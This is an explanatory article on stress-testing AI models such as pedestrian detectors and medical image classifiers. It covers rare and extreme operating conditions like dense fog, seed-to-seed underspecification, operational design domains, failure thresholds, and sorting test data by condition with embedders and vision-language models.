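# Stress-testing AI models for rare and extreme operating conditions

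## What a stress test measures and why average scores hide rare conditions

A stress test measures how well an AI model performs under one specified condition, such as dense fog, instead of on average. To train a model, a developer collects training data, such as street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. The developer keeps other marked examples back as a test set, and the model's failure rate is the share of these it gets wrong. For a pedestrian detector, the most important failure rate is usually the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it does not find.

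The test set normally comes from the same source as the training data, with the same cameras, streets and seasons in the same proportions. A low failure rate on it supports only the claim that the model will do about as well on more data with the same mix. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, warn that such a score can be an unreliable estimate of accuracy on new data. The causes they name are scanner upgrades, changes in how staff take the images and a different patient population. These are all examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

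Much distribution shift consists of changes in operating conditions. An operating condition is a describable state of the world or the sensor in which the model must work, such as fog, night, or a given make of scanner. A shift may change how often a condition occurs or introduce one that the training data lacked.

### The arithmetic of an average

In a hypothetical test, a pedestrian detector is run on 50,000 images, each containing one pedestrian. Dense fog appears in 200 of the images. The detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in fog and 2% of those in the other images.

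| Images | Number | Pedestrians missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everything else | 49,800 | 996 | 2% |
| Whole test set | 50,000 | 1,036 | 2.07% |

If fog did no harm at all, the overall miss rate would be 2.00%. A tenfold rise in misses therefore moves the headline figure by seven hundredths of a percentage point. The reason is plain once the average is written out. Let *s* be the share of images that show the condition, *r* the miss rate in it and *q* the miss rate elsewhere. Then

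overall miss rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q* = *q* + *s* × (*r* − *q*).

Fog raises the miss rate by 18 points (*r* − *q*), but this is multiplied by *s*, which is 0.004, so the total rises by only 0.072 points. The standard error of a 2% rate measured on 50,000 images is about 0.06 points, so a reader couldn't tell from the total that anything was wrong. Even a detector that missed every pedestrian in fog would have a total miss rate of 2.39%.

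Average scores are even more misleading when used to compare versions of a model. Suppose an update lowers the miss rate outside fog from 2.0% to 1.9% but raises it in fog from 2% to 20%. The detector now misses about 986 pedestrians instead of 1,000. The overall score improves, so a team that picks versions by that score will ship the update.

The overall miss rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. On a stretch of coast where one image in ten shows dense fog, the same detector misses 3.8% of pedestrians, nearly twice the 2.07% measured in testing. This is the mildest form of distribution shift, and testers can calculate its effect in advance if they know the miss rate in each condition, but not from the overall rate alone.

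Hospital data show the same thing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The network found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network had found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures. By these figures, cervical fractures make up about an eighth of the cases but more than half of the 12 or so misses.

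The same researchers also tested a widely copied chest X-ray model on detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on these cases and 0.77 on those without a drain. The model had apparently learned to look for the tube, and it did worst on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The example is more worrying because these patients made up one in five cases, so they were not rare. An average score weights each group by its size in the test set and ignores how much harm a failure there would do.

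Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could see these gaps only because a radiologist had divided the data into segments. A segment, often called a "slice" in the literature, is a subset of the test data that shares a condition. The simplest way to form segments is to use recorded information, such as the patient's age or the time of day. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), however, clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have available. Several groups have instead tried sorting images by their position in an embedding space, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes. An embedder, which is a pretrained network, turns each input into a list of numbers called its embedding. Similar inputs lie close together in this space, so a tester can find foggy images that nobody has labelled as foggy.

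### Rare conditions and extreme conditions

Rare and extreme conditions call for different evidence. A rare condition seldom occurs in use, so it supplies few test examples. An extreme condition has an intensity at or beyond the edge of the training data. The fog in the example is rare because it appears in only 200 of 50,000 images. Suppose that no training image shows fog with visibility below 80 metres. Fog with a visibility of 30 metres is then extreme for this detector, even on a mountain road that has such fog every week.

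A rare condition is hard to test because there are few examples of it. The 200 fog images are real and the detector was trained on similar ones, so the only serious doubt is how precise the 20% figure is. A tester can resolve it by finding more real fog images in existing footage or by sending a car out to record them on foggy mornings, but must report the margin of error in the meantime.

More images of the same kind don't show how a model performs in an extreme condition. Two thousand pictures of fog with visibility of 80 metres or more would give an excellent estimate of the miss rate in that fog, but to extend the estimate to 30 metres, the tester has to assume that misses keep rising at the same pace. The detector may just as well decline slowly and then fail altogether once pedestrians no longer stand out from the background. The evidence has to come from outside the existing data,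 either from staged trials or from artificial fog that the tester thickens step by step. Artificial fog may not resemble real fog, however. The tester can check the imitation against the few real examples of a rare condition, but an extreme condition may have none, in which case the conclusion has to be weaker.

A condition can be both rare and extreme, as a record-breaking storm is. Other conditions have no scale of intensity but still fall outside the training range. One example is the use of a new model of hospital scanner, which may produce most of a clinic's images from the day it arrives. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, point out that a proper test on real images under such conditions would need a large enough set of labelled cases, matched to the original test set. That set may not exist for rare conditions,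 new scanners or single clinical sites.

### Underspecification

Besides concealing a model's weakness, a good average can be misleading for another reason. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) uses "pipeline" to mean the whole procedure by which developers train and validate a model, and calls a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. These models can behave very differently in use.

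A single number, the random seed, sets the random internal numbers that training starts from and the random order of the examples. Many settings of a large network fit the training data equally well, and the seed determines which of them training arrives at. Two detectors trained with different seeds might each miss 1,036 of the 50,000 pedestrians, but the first might miss 40 in fog and the second 12. Their overall scores would be the same, and nothing in the training procedure favors the second.

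D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. They tested every copy on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on strongly corrupted versions of the same images. In the paper's 2020 version, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly all the copies scored between 75.7% and 76.1% on the ordinary images and between roughly 15% and 24.5% on the pixelated ones. A developer who sees only a copy's ordinary score can't tell whether it is near the bottom or the top of the pixelated range.

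D'Amour and Heller (2021) add in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that a copy's result on one corruption may be a poor guide to its result on another, so a model that handles motion blur well may still handle poor contrast badly. They saw a similar pattern in a larger model pretrained on 300 million images and in medical models. Networks that look for diabetic eye disease varied more from seed to seed on a type of camera absent from their training data than standard validation suggested. Networks that classify skin conditions varied from seed to seed within skin-type groups, while their overall accuracy held steady.

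Differences between seeds in ordinary test scores are mostly noise from a finite test set, as Jordan (2023) showed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. If networks from different seeds make their errors independently from one image to the next, and a share *e* of them gets a given image wrong, then the variance of the test score over *n* images should be the sum of *e* × (1 − *e*) over all images, divided by *n*². Any variance above that (after a tiny correction) reflects real differences in quality. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks that differed only in seed and found a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the standard images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings in place of photographs, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. That is still far smaller than the spread on pixelated images, so the size of the effect depends heavily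 on the condition. Jordan reports that the cause is unknown.

The effect persists in current systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times from the same starting weights, changing only the random seed. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to those used for adaptation, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The model that scored best on the familiar recordings had the highest error rate on Common Voice. Adapting on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the seed's effect on gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it. For a version with eight billion parameters, the spread on Common Voice was smaller, at 2.66 points across three seeds.

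A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. A developer who retrains the detector with the same code and data has to test it in fog again. Comparisons between competing models need the same caution. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed-to-seed variation to a statistical framework for comparing medical imaging models, and uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence is then needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

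### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. One of them, the stratified test, divides existing test data into segments and compares the model's performance across them. The fog table above and the radiologist's sorting of hip fractures are both examples. To prepare a stratified test, a tester sorts the data by condition, using records or an embedder. The weakness of this kind of test is that segments differ in more than one respect. Foggy images may also be darker or come from country roads, in which case fog does not account for all of the 18 points.

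A shifted test measures a model's average performance on new data that differs from the training data in a specified way. The new data may be real, like the photographs from the unfamiliar eye camera. A tester can also create it by perturbation, which is a controlled change to an input that imitates a condition and leaves the correct answer known. For example, adding artificial fog to a street scene doesn't change the pedestrian's position. Islam and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast and sharpness of medical images at six severity levels, which are numbered steps in the strength of a perturbation.

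In a contrastive test, the tester changes one thing about each image and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should not. Suppose the detector misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 clear images and 200 after the tester has added fog. A shifted test gives only the new miss rate of 20%. A contrastive test compares each image with its foggy copy, and might show that the detector lost 185 pedestrians it had found before and found 5 it had missed. Since the two copies are otherwise identical, the added fog must be the cause. The stratified test lacks this control, but the fog in a contrastive test is artificial. Stammel and colleagues argue that simple changes of brightness or contrast can make a model look sturdier than it is, because developers often use the same changes to vary the images during training.

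The tester first chooses the conditions and decides what counts as a failure in each, then sorts the existing data by condition and searches the remaining data for unnamed groups where the model fails. Next, the tester runs the model on perturbed data, and on generated images where simple perturbations are too crude. The tester then calculates margins of error for the failure rates, compares the rates with any recorded failures in real conditions, and reports the result. Once the model is in service, someone has to watch for conditions that the tests left out.

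## Choosing the conditions to test and defining failure

No one can test the claim that a pedestrian detector "works in bad weather", because it doesn't specify which weather, how severe, or what the detector has to achieve in it. A tester needs a list of conditions with measurable limits and a pass-or-fail rule for each. Makers of self-driving vehicles already write such lists, called operational design domains, to state the conditions for which they designed a system.

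### The operational design domain

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a taxonomy for these lists. It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves only under certain conditions, since a vehicle that could drive anywhere would need no list. The taxonomy has three main branches. Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, such as lanes and junctions. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Environmental conditions are weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity, with weather divided into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

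An earlier British specification, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), has the same three branches and suggests numbers for many of the entries. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100. It classes fog as a particulate, along with dust, smoke and volcanic ash. In one example, the organisers of a trial in a London park set limits that a tester can turn into tests: rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, wind up to 15 metres a second, and light or moderate snow.

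The wording of the list matters most for rare conditions. Under BSI's rules, a developer who writes only "particulates" has promised that the system can handle everything under that heading, including volcanic ash. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts restrictive definitions, which include only what the developer lists, with permissive ones, which include everything the developer does not rule out. A condition that nobody thought of is therefore included only under a permissive definition, which makes the developer responsible for it even though it was never tested.

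Limits may also depend on one another. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 miles an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A plain checklist can't express this, which is one reason to write the domain as a set of statements about the attributes, as *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) does. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the idea of an operating domain to farming and warns against fuzzy boundaries. A hospital's version might list makes of scanner, exposure settings and patient groups.

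The design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed to handle. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions where the system will work, which often extend beyond the design domain. Suppose a car's design domain ends at fog with 50 metres of visibility, but its owner lives on a mountain road that has 30-metre fog every week. The car will meet fog it wasn't designed for, and ISO expects it to carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. Tests therefore have to cover conditions inside the design domain, at its boundary and beyond it.

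### Choosing by frequency, harm and plausibility

The full tree is too large to test. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) extended part of the ISO taxonomy and got 232 concepts, including 12 weather conditions. The 232 concepts form 26,796 pairs, not counting variations in strength. Skoglund and colleagues note that developers often leave out the long tail of unlikely situations. This is defensible only if the omitted situations carry little enough risk, so frequency can't be the only criterion for choosing what to test.

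The harm a model's mistake causes depends on what happens afterward. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes such an analysis for SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that runs only in simulation. Its developers rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", an emergency stop for a pedestrian who isn't there, as somewhat less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver cannot counteract it. A fog test should therefore count false alarms as well as misses.

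SMIRK's design domain contains only clear daytime weather, and its rating for missed pedestrians would not hold in fog, where the driver can't see much either. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a year, 30,000 of them in heavy rain and 4,000 in dense fog. If each condition raises the miss rate by ten percentage points, rain causes 3,000 extra misses and fog 400, so on frequency alone the tester would start with rain. But if drivers correct 95% of the extra misses in rain and only half of those in fog, 150 remain uncorrected in rain and 200 in fog. The tester would then start with fog, even though it is more than seven times rarer.

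Developers can rule out conditions that are physically implausible where the detector will be used. Salt spray, for example, matters only near the coast. Dense fog seldom lasts in a gale, so a test combining them would use images the detector will rarely have to process, but BSI does tell developers to consider heavy rain with a strong breeze. A condition only has to be possible to be included, so a storm stronger than any on record may well qualify.

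The tester must also ask whether a condition can affect the model. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) keeps conditions that affect sight, such as fog and snow, or vehicle dynamics, such as ice, and leaves out wind and temperature. Ice matters even for a camera-based detector, because it lengthens the braking distance and so the distance at which the detector has to find a pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, chose perturbations similarly. They compared 50 ready-made ones with a checklist of hazards to machine vision and found that 45 could lead to a hazard. After dropping those whose strength can't vary continuously, they kept one for each checklist entry, which left eight.

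### Severity in measurable units

Standard sets of corrupted images usually number their severity levels from 1 to 5. A report that a detector fails at "fog level 4" is of little use to a road authority, because nobody can measure level 4 on a road. For fog, BSI recommends the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air cuts a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its strength. This is the meaning of "visibility" in what follows. If the fog is uniform and its visibility is *V* metres, then the share of a pedestrian's light that reaches a camera directly from *d* metres away is

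share = 0.05^(*d* / *V*).

| Visibility | Light arriving from 20 metres | Light arriving from 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% | 55% |
| 120 m | 61% | 37% |
| 80 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 14% | 2% |

Fog scatters light, so a pedestrian seen through it fades into grey. Difficulty doesn't rise evenly as visibility falls. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, a drop in visibility from 80 to 30 metres removes a far larger share of the remaining light than a drop from 200 to 80. Distance matters as much as fog. A pedestrian 20 metres away when visibility is 40 metres is exactly as faint as one 40 metres away when visibility is 80 metres, so a miss rate should be reported with both distance and visibility.

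Visibility in this sense applies directly only to sensors that use the same light as the human eye. Other conditions need their own units. For rain, BSI asks for the millimetres to be stated with the period and area of the measurement, because a short burst over the car can be much heavier than the average at the nearest gauge.

Hu and colleagues measured severity from the image instead. Their "visual change" score is 0 if the perturbation is invisible or improves the picture, and rises towards 1 as the picture loses information. This makes sense because the same setting affects images differently. For example, brightening helps in a dark scene but hurts in a bright one. The score also makes frost and blur comparable. However, a driver can't determine the score by looking at the weather, so it can supplement visibility in metres but not replace it.

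### Metamorphic relations and thresholds

A metamorphic relation states how the correct answer must change, if at all, when the input changes in a given way, so the tester can reuse existing labels. Often the answer must stay the same. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) applies this rule to changes in blur, brightness and zoom, and scores a model by the share of perturbed inputs it still classifies correctly. In other cases the answer must change predictably. If the tester mirrors a street scene, a pedestrian detected 200 pixels from the left edge must now appear 200 pixels from the right. If the tester converts an electricity forecaster's input from kilowatts to megawatts, the forecast must shrink by a factor of 1,000.

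Hu and colleagues turn the "same answer" relation into two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be right at least as often after the perturbation as before, while prediction-preservation requires its answers to stay the same, whether right or wrong. In the contrastive test described earlier, added fog cut the detector's accuracy from 98% to 80%. Of the 1,000 pedestrians, the detector missed 185 it had found without the fog and found 5 it had missed, so 81% of its predictions stayed the same, including those for 15 pedestrians it missed both times. Checking prediction-preservation requires no labels, so a tester can use any amount of raw footage, but a detector can do well on it by being consistently wrong.

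SMIRK's developers set absolute thresholds instead. Their detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images. They added a rule for video that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians at random in each image would fail this rule, because only about 96% of its sequences would pass. It would need a miss rate of roughly 3.3% to reach 99%. In fog, consecutive images are nearly alike, so misses are likely to come in runs, which makes the rule even harder to satisfy.

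SMIRK's developers also required 93% accuracy within 80 metres. They took that figure from an example in published safety guidance, then checked it in their own trials. A tester can instead base a threshold on how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the developer of the invented fleet will tolerate at most 100 uncorrected misses a year in fog. Since drivers correct half of the detector's misses, it may miss up to 200 of the 4,000 pedestrians, or 5%.

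### When no person could see the pedestrian

The relation between a clear image and its foggy copy no longer holds once the fog completely hides the pedestrian. The label is still correct because the pedestrian is still on the road, but the image no longer contains any evidence of the pedestrian.

Hu and colleagues estimated such limits by having about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in perturbed photographs and finding how much the images could change visually without affecting human performance. For frost, the limit was 0.84 when performance was measured by correct answers and 0.91 when it was measured by unchanged answers. These values apply to recognising cars, so a tester who wants a limit for pedestrians in fog has to recruit a new panel.

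Suppose the panel can't find the pedestrian in 400 of 1,000 images with 30-metre fog. The detector misses all 400, and 120 of the other 600. The tester can then do one of three things:

- Exclude the 400 images. The miss rate is 120 in 600, or 20%. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it understates the danger to pedestrians if the car really drives in such fog.
- Count them as failures. The miss rate is 520 in 1,000, or 52%, which is the rate that people on the road would face.
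- Require the model to abstain by signalling that it cannot see. If it does so for 380 of the 400 and for none of the others, 140 silent misses remain, or 14%. The tester has to report the 38% of abstentions as well, since a detector that always abstained would have no silent misses at all.

Abstention protects people only if the vehicle then responds safely. To avoid ghost braking, SMIRK rejects images that look unlike its training data, and the car does not brake after a rejection. If SMIRK rejected an image of a pedestrian in thick fog, the car would not brake for them. BSI describes better responses, such as slowing down, handing control to the driver or coming to a stop.

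The choice between these treatments should depend on the design domain. Where the developer has promised that the car will work, an unreadable image counts as a system failure, even though no camera could have done better. Outside that domain, the system should abstain and fall back. The tester should choose the treatment before running the test, because the same detector scored 14%, 20% and 52% under the different treatments above.

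### Random noise and structured failures

All of this assumes that the tester can imitate the condition. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, a position paper by Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), argues that the usual perturbations fail to do this for models that forecast series such as hourly electricity demand. Researchers typically add random noise to the past values or mask some of them. Noise drawn independently for each hour has no onset or peak, and it does not link one variable to another. In a heat wave, by contrast, demand climbs, peaks and falls back over several days, and temperature rises with it. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, record heating demand, frozen generators and sensor outages happened at the same time.

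If the noise in each hour is independent and has a standard deviation of 5%, the errors largely cancel over a three-day heat wave, and their 72-hour average has a standard deviation of only 0.6%. A surge that raises demand by 20% throughout is about 34 standard deviations away, so random noise will almost never produce it. A forecasting model that smooths its input could be little affected by the noise and still fail badly in the surge.

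Zhao and colleagues want testers to apply a "failure operator" to real data instead. This is a program with settings an expert would recognise, such as the size and length of a surge, and the test gets predictably harder as those settings increase. Testers would then report results for each setting rather than one average. Zhao and colleagues answer the objection that larger models will have seen enough disasters by noting that the next disaster may be new. Some critics would prefer records of real events to synthetic ones. Zhao and colleagues reply that such records are scarce and that a synthetic event is valid if it preserves the structure of a real one. This reply is less convincing, because testers can check the structure only against real events, which are scarce.

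Their argument works against independent noise but not against simple perturbations. A surge that climbs for two days, holds for one and then fades can be described with four numbers, so any laboratory can rerun it exactly. Noise and masking also have the advantage that the correct answer is known. Masking a day of meter readings doesn't change how much electricity the city used, so the demand recorded afterward is still the right forecast. If the tester adds a heat wave that lasts into the forecast period, the recorded demand is no longer right. Someone has to calculate a new target from assumptions about how demand responds to heat, and a forecast that differs from that target may be the correct one. Zhao and colleagues allow for a changed target, but they list the calibration of scenarios against documented failures as an open problem, and their main text contains no experiment showing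 that scenario tests predict real failures better than noise does.

Simple perturbations are therefore better for routine checks each time a developer retrains the model. Structured scenarios require more assumptions, but these are justified for the conditions that rank highest for harm. In the fog example, the simple test adds uniform fog to a still image, while the structured one has a car enter a fog bank where visibility drops from 200 to 50 metres within seconds.

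### A specification for fog

Suppose the car is allowed to drive at up to 40 kilometres an hour in fog. At that speed, with a delay of half a second and moderate braking (5 metres per second squared), it stops in about 18 metres, so the detector has to find pedestrians within 20 metres. The 5% threshold comes from the harm calculation, and the limits on false alarms and video sequences follow SMIRK's.

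| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Daytime fog without rain or snow, in light above 2,000 lux |
| Range | Visibility of 200, 120, 80, 50 and 30 metres, and a fog bank from 200 to 50 metres. The design domain ends at 50 metres |
| Metric | Miss rate for pedestrians up to 20 metres ahead, separately at each visibility; false alarms per image |
| Threshold from 200 to 50 metres | At most 5% missed. Unreadable images and abstentions count as misses |
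| Threshold at 30 metres | At most 5% missed without a signal, and the car comes to a safe stop after every signal |
| Threshold in the fog bank | No more than one miss in 99% of five-image sequences |
| False alarms | At most 1 per 1,000 images at every visibility |
| Evidence from 200 to 80 metres | Real images with known visibility, including empty roads |
| Evidence at 50 and 30 metres and in the fog bank | Staged trials, and artificial fog that the tester has compared with real fog at 80 metres |
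| Margin of error | Its upper end must lie below the threshold for each miss rate |

The 20% miss rate measured earlier in dense fog does not yet show that the detector fails this specification. That figure combines pedestrians at every distance and fog of every density in the test set, and many of the 40 missed pedestrians may have been more than 20 metres away. The tester has to sort the 200 images by visibility, along with any unlabelled foggy images.

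## Sorting existing test data by condition with a pretrained embedder

A set of 50,000 street images seldom comes with a record of the weather in each one. At five seconds an image, a person would need about 70 hours to look through them all for fog, and would have to start again for the next condition. An embedder cuts this to about an hour, because a short program picks out the images whose embeddings suggest fog and a person checks only those. The tester runs the embedder once and can reuse the stored embeddings for rain, night or any other condition in the specification.

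The tester can specify a condition such as fog by describing it in words, training a small classifier on labelled images, or supplying a few example images. A slower alternative is to skip the embeddings and query a model that takes both images and text as input. All of these methods work only for conditions that somebody has already named.

### Text prompts

CLIP is a joint embedder, meaning that it places images and text in the same space. Its developers trained two networks, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned images. Training pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. A picture of a foggy street should therefore lie close to the phrase "a street in thick fog", so the tester can search for fog without any labelled images.

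The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*,

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The result lies between −1 and 1. One similarity is hard to interpret alone, so the tester compares several prompts, such as fog, rain and clear weather, and converts their similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1. The softmax formula does this:

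share of prompt *k* = exp(*s*ₖ / *τ*) / sum over all prompts *j* of exp(*s*ⱼ / *τ*).

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect each prompt's share. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the fog prompt, 0.25 to the clear one and 0.24 to the rain one. The fog prompt gets a share of 84% with *τ* = 0.01, but only 34% with *τ* = 1, barely more than the others. A threshold of 50% would flag the image only at the lower temperature, so these shares are not real probabilities. The tester has to set the threshold using a few hundred hand-labelled images, and set it again after any change to the temperature or the list of prompts. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a snowy image may end up under fog if the list has no prompt for snow.

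The score also depends on how the condition is worded. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) averages the text embeddings of several descriptions of the same condition and rescales the result to length 1. This makes the score less sensitive to wording, but the paper still lists that sensitivity as a limitation. The paper also tests how well CLIP recognises conditions. The researchers altered a random half of the ImageNet photographs in one way at a time and used CLIP to decide whether each image had been altered, so guessing would score 50%. Two versions of the method scored 89% and 94% for artificial fog and 87% for snow, but only about 60% for blur and about 58% for brightness.

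When fog is rare, even a program with 94% accuracy can flag more clear images than foggy ones. If it is wrong on 6% of each, it finds 188 of the 200 foggy images in the example but also flags 2,988 of the 49,800 clear ones.

Text prompts probably work best for conditions that people mention in captions. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP and found that they recognised objects about 7 percentage points more accurately when the prompt named the object's colour than when it named its material. Captions in three large training collections mention colours about four times as often as materials. People write "foggy morning" under a photograph but hardly ever "visibility of 80 metres", so a prompt can find fog but can't be relied on to measure how thick it is. Prompts work even less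 well on specialised images. In *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), CLIP sorted images of document pages into categories from text descriptions with an average accuracy of only 36%, partly because the descriptions were ambiguous.

The choice of embedder can matter as much as the prompt. *SearchAD* (2026) compares eight models on searching driving images for rare content, using average precision, which is 100% when every wanted image ranks above all the others. Scores for fog scenes ranged from 3% to 77%. The best model for fog scored only 10% on snow, where the top score was 42%. A tester should therefore try two or three embedders on each condition before relying on one.

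### A linear probe

With a few hundred labelled images, the tester can train a linear probe, a classifier that gives each number in the embedding a fixed weight. The embedder itself doesn't change. For weights *w* and a constant *b*,

fog score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *u* + *b*))).

A probe can learn distinctions that are hard to put into words, such as the difference between fog and a dirty lens. To learn this, the examples without fog have to include dirty lenses, overcast skies and low sun as well as sunny streets.

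The labels may come from the tester's own images or from a public collection. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) describes a collection of 503,875 images, each labelled by three people for weather type and for low, medium or high intensity. The images come from only 227 videos, about 2,200 per video, and images from the same video are often nearly identical. If testers train the probe on some images from a video and check it on others, they will overestimate its accuracy. They should use all the images from a given video or drive for either training or checking, not both.

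The probe's score also depends on how common fog was among its training examples. Suppose the tester trains it on 200 images with fog and 200 without, and that its scores are accurate for such an even mix. In the test set, fog makes up only 0.4% of the images. The odds of fog are then

odds in the test set = score / (1 − score) × 0.004 / 0.996.

An image that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of showing fog in the even mix, but only about a 3.5% chance in the test set. The score has to reach 0.996 before fog is more likely than not. That threshold is too strict for sorting, because a person will check the flagged images anyway. A better threshold is the score that, say, 95% of labelled fog images exceed, measured on images the probe wasn't trained on. The tester can then count how many test set images exceed it. If there are too many to check, the tester has to raise the threshold and accept missing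 more fog images.

Training a linear probe can improve accuracy on ordinary images but make it less robust to difficult conditions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden et al., 2025) reports that switching from text prompts to linear probes raised accuracy on clean images from 56% to 88%, but lowered a score for robustness to snow-like specks from 54% to 36%. Those probes classified vehicles, not weather, but a fog probe trained only on dry daytime scenes could fail in the same way when fog comes with rain or darkness, so its labelled images should include those combinations.

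### Neighbours of example images

A tester with only a handful of foggy images can use them to find others in the test set. One method computes the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and each example's, then ranks the test images by their closest match. Another averages the examples' embeddings into a single prototype and ranks the test images by their similarity to it. A single odd example affects the prototype method less, but the average of thick daytime fog and thin fog at night may resemble neither, so the first method is better when the examples are mixed.

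Massiceti and colleagues found that a few example images greatly improve CLIP's recognition of objects that it identifies poorly by name, such as the canes that blind people use. Average accuracy was 42% with names, about 50% with longer written descriptions, and 86% with prototypes made from five images of each object. In cluttered scenes, the prototypes reached no more than 55%. A foggy street is also a cluttered scene, and the images closest to it in the embedding space may share its buildings or traffic rather than its weather. Choosing example images from different streets reduces this problem.

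The tester can set the similarity threshold by holding back some known fog images. With 60 images, 40 might serve as examples and the other 20 could be used to choose the threshold. If 19 of the 20 have a similarity of at least 0.82 to their closest example, a threshold of 0.82 should find roughly 95% of similar fog images. It may find a much smaller share of fog images that look different from all 60.

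### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image, so the tester can ask directly whether a picture shows fog. The search requires no labelled images, but the tester still needs some to check the answers.

Ünal and colleagues measured in May 2026 how well such models recognise driving conditions. For each of the 232 concepts in their extended taxonomy, they collected ten public images that showed it clearly, mostly by day, which made 2,320 images. The score was recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept. They first tried nine ways of asking, all with the model GPT-4o:

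| Way of asking | Recall |
|---|---|
| One list of all 232 concepts | 0.40 |
| The same, then a request to check the answers | 0.36 |
| Street type first, then concepts that fit it | 0.22 |
| Five separate requests to "experts" on weather, signs and so on | 0.59 |
| Five experts, each with step-by-step instructions | 0.73 |

The table leaves out four variants with recalls between 0.53 and 0.68. Step-by-step instructions helped most. The weather expert, for instance, was told to look for precipitation or poor visibility, identify the cause from visible signs, and then grade its strength. Methods that built later answers on earlier ones did badly. Ünal and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes carrying forward.

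They then put the best set of questions to four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a recall of 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Molmo-72B 0.45. On weather alone, Maverick led with 0.77, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.72. But weather accounts for only 120 of the images, so that lead amounts to six images and could easily be chance. Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is insufficient for a car that has to recognise on its own when it has left its design domain. Sorting a test set is offline work, for which they consider the models usable because a missed condition does less harm and people can correct the errors.

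All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so current models may well do better. Each image had only one label, which is a more lasting weakness. The 2,320 images therefore don't show how often a model labels a fog-free image as foggy, and a tester needs to know that rate when 99.6% of the images have no fog.

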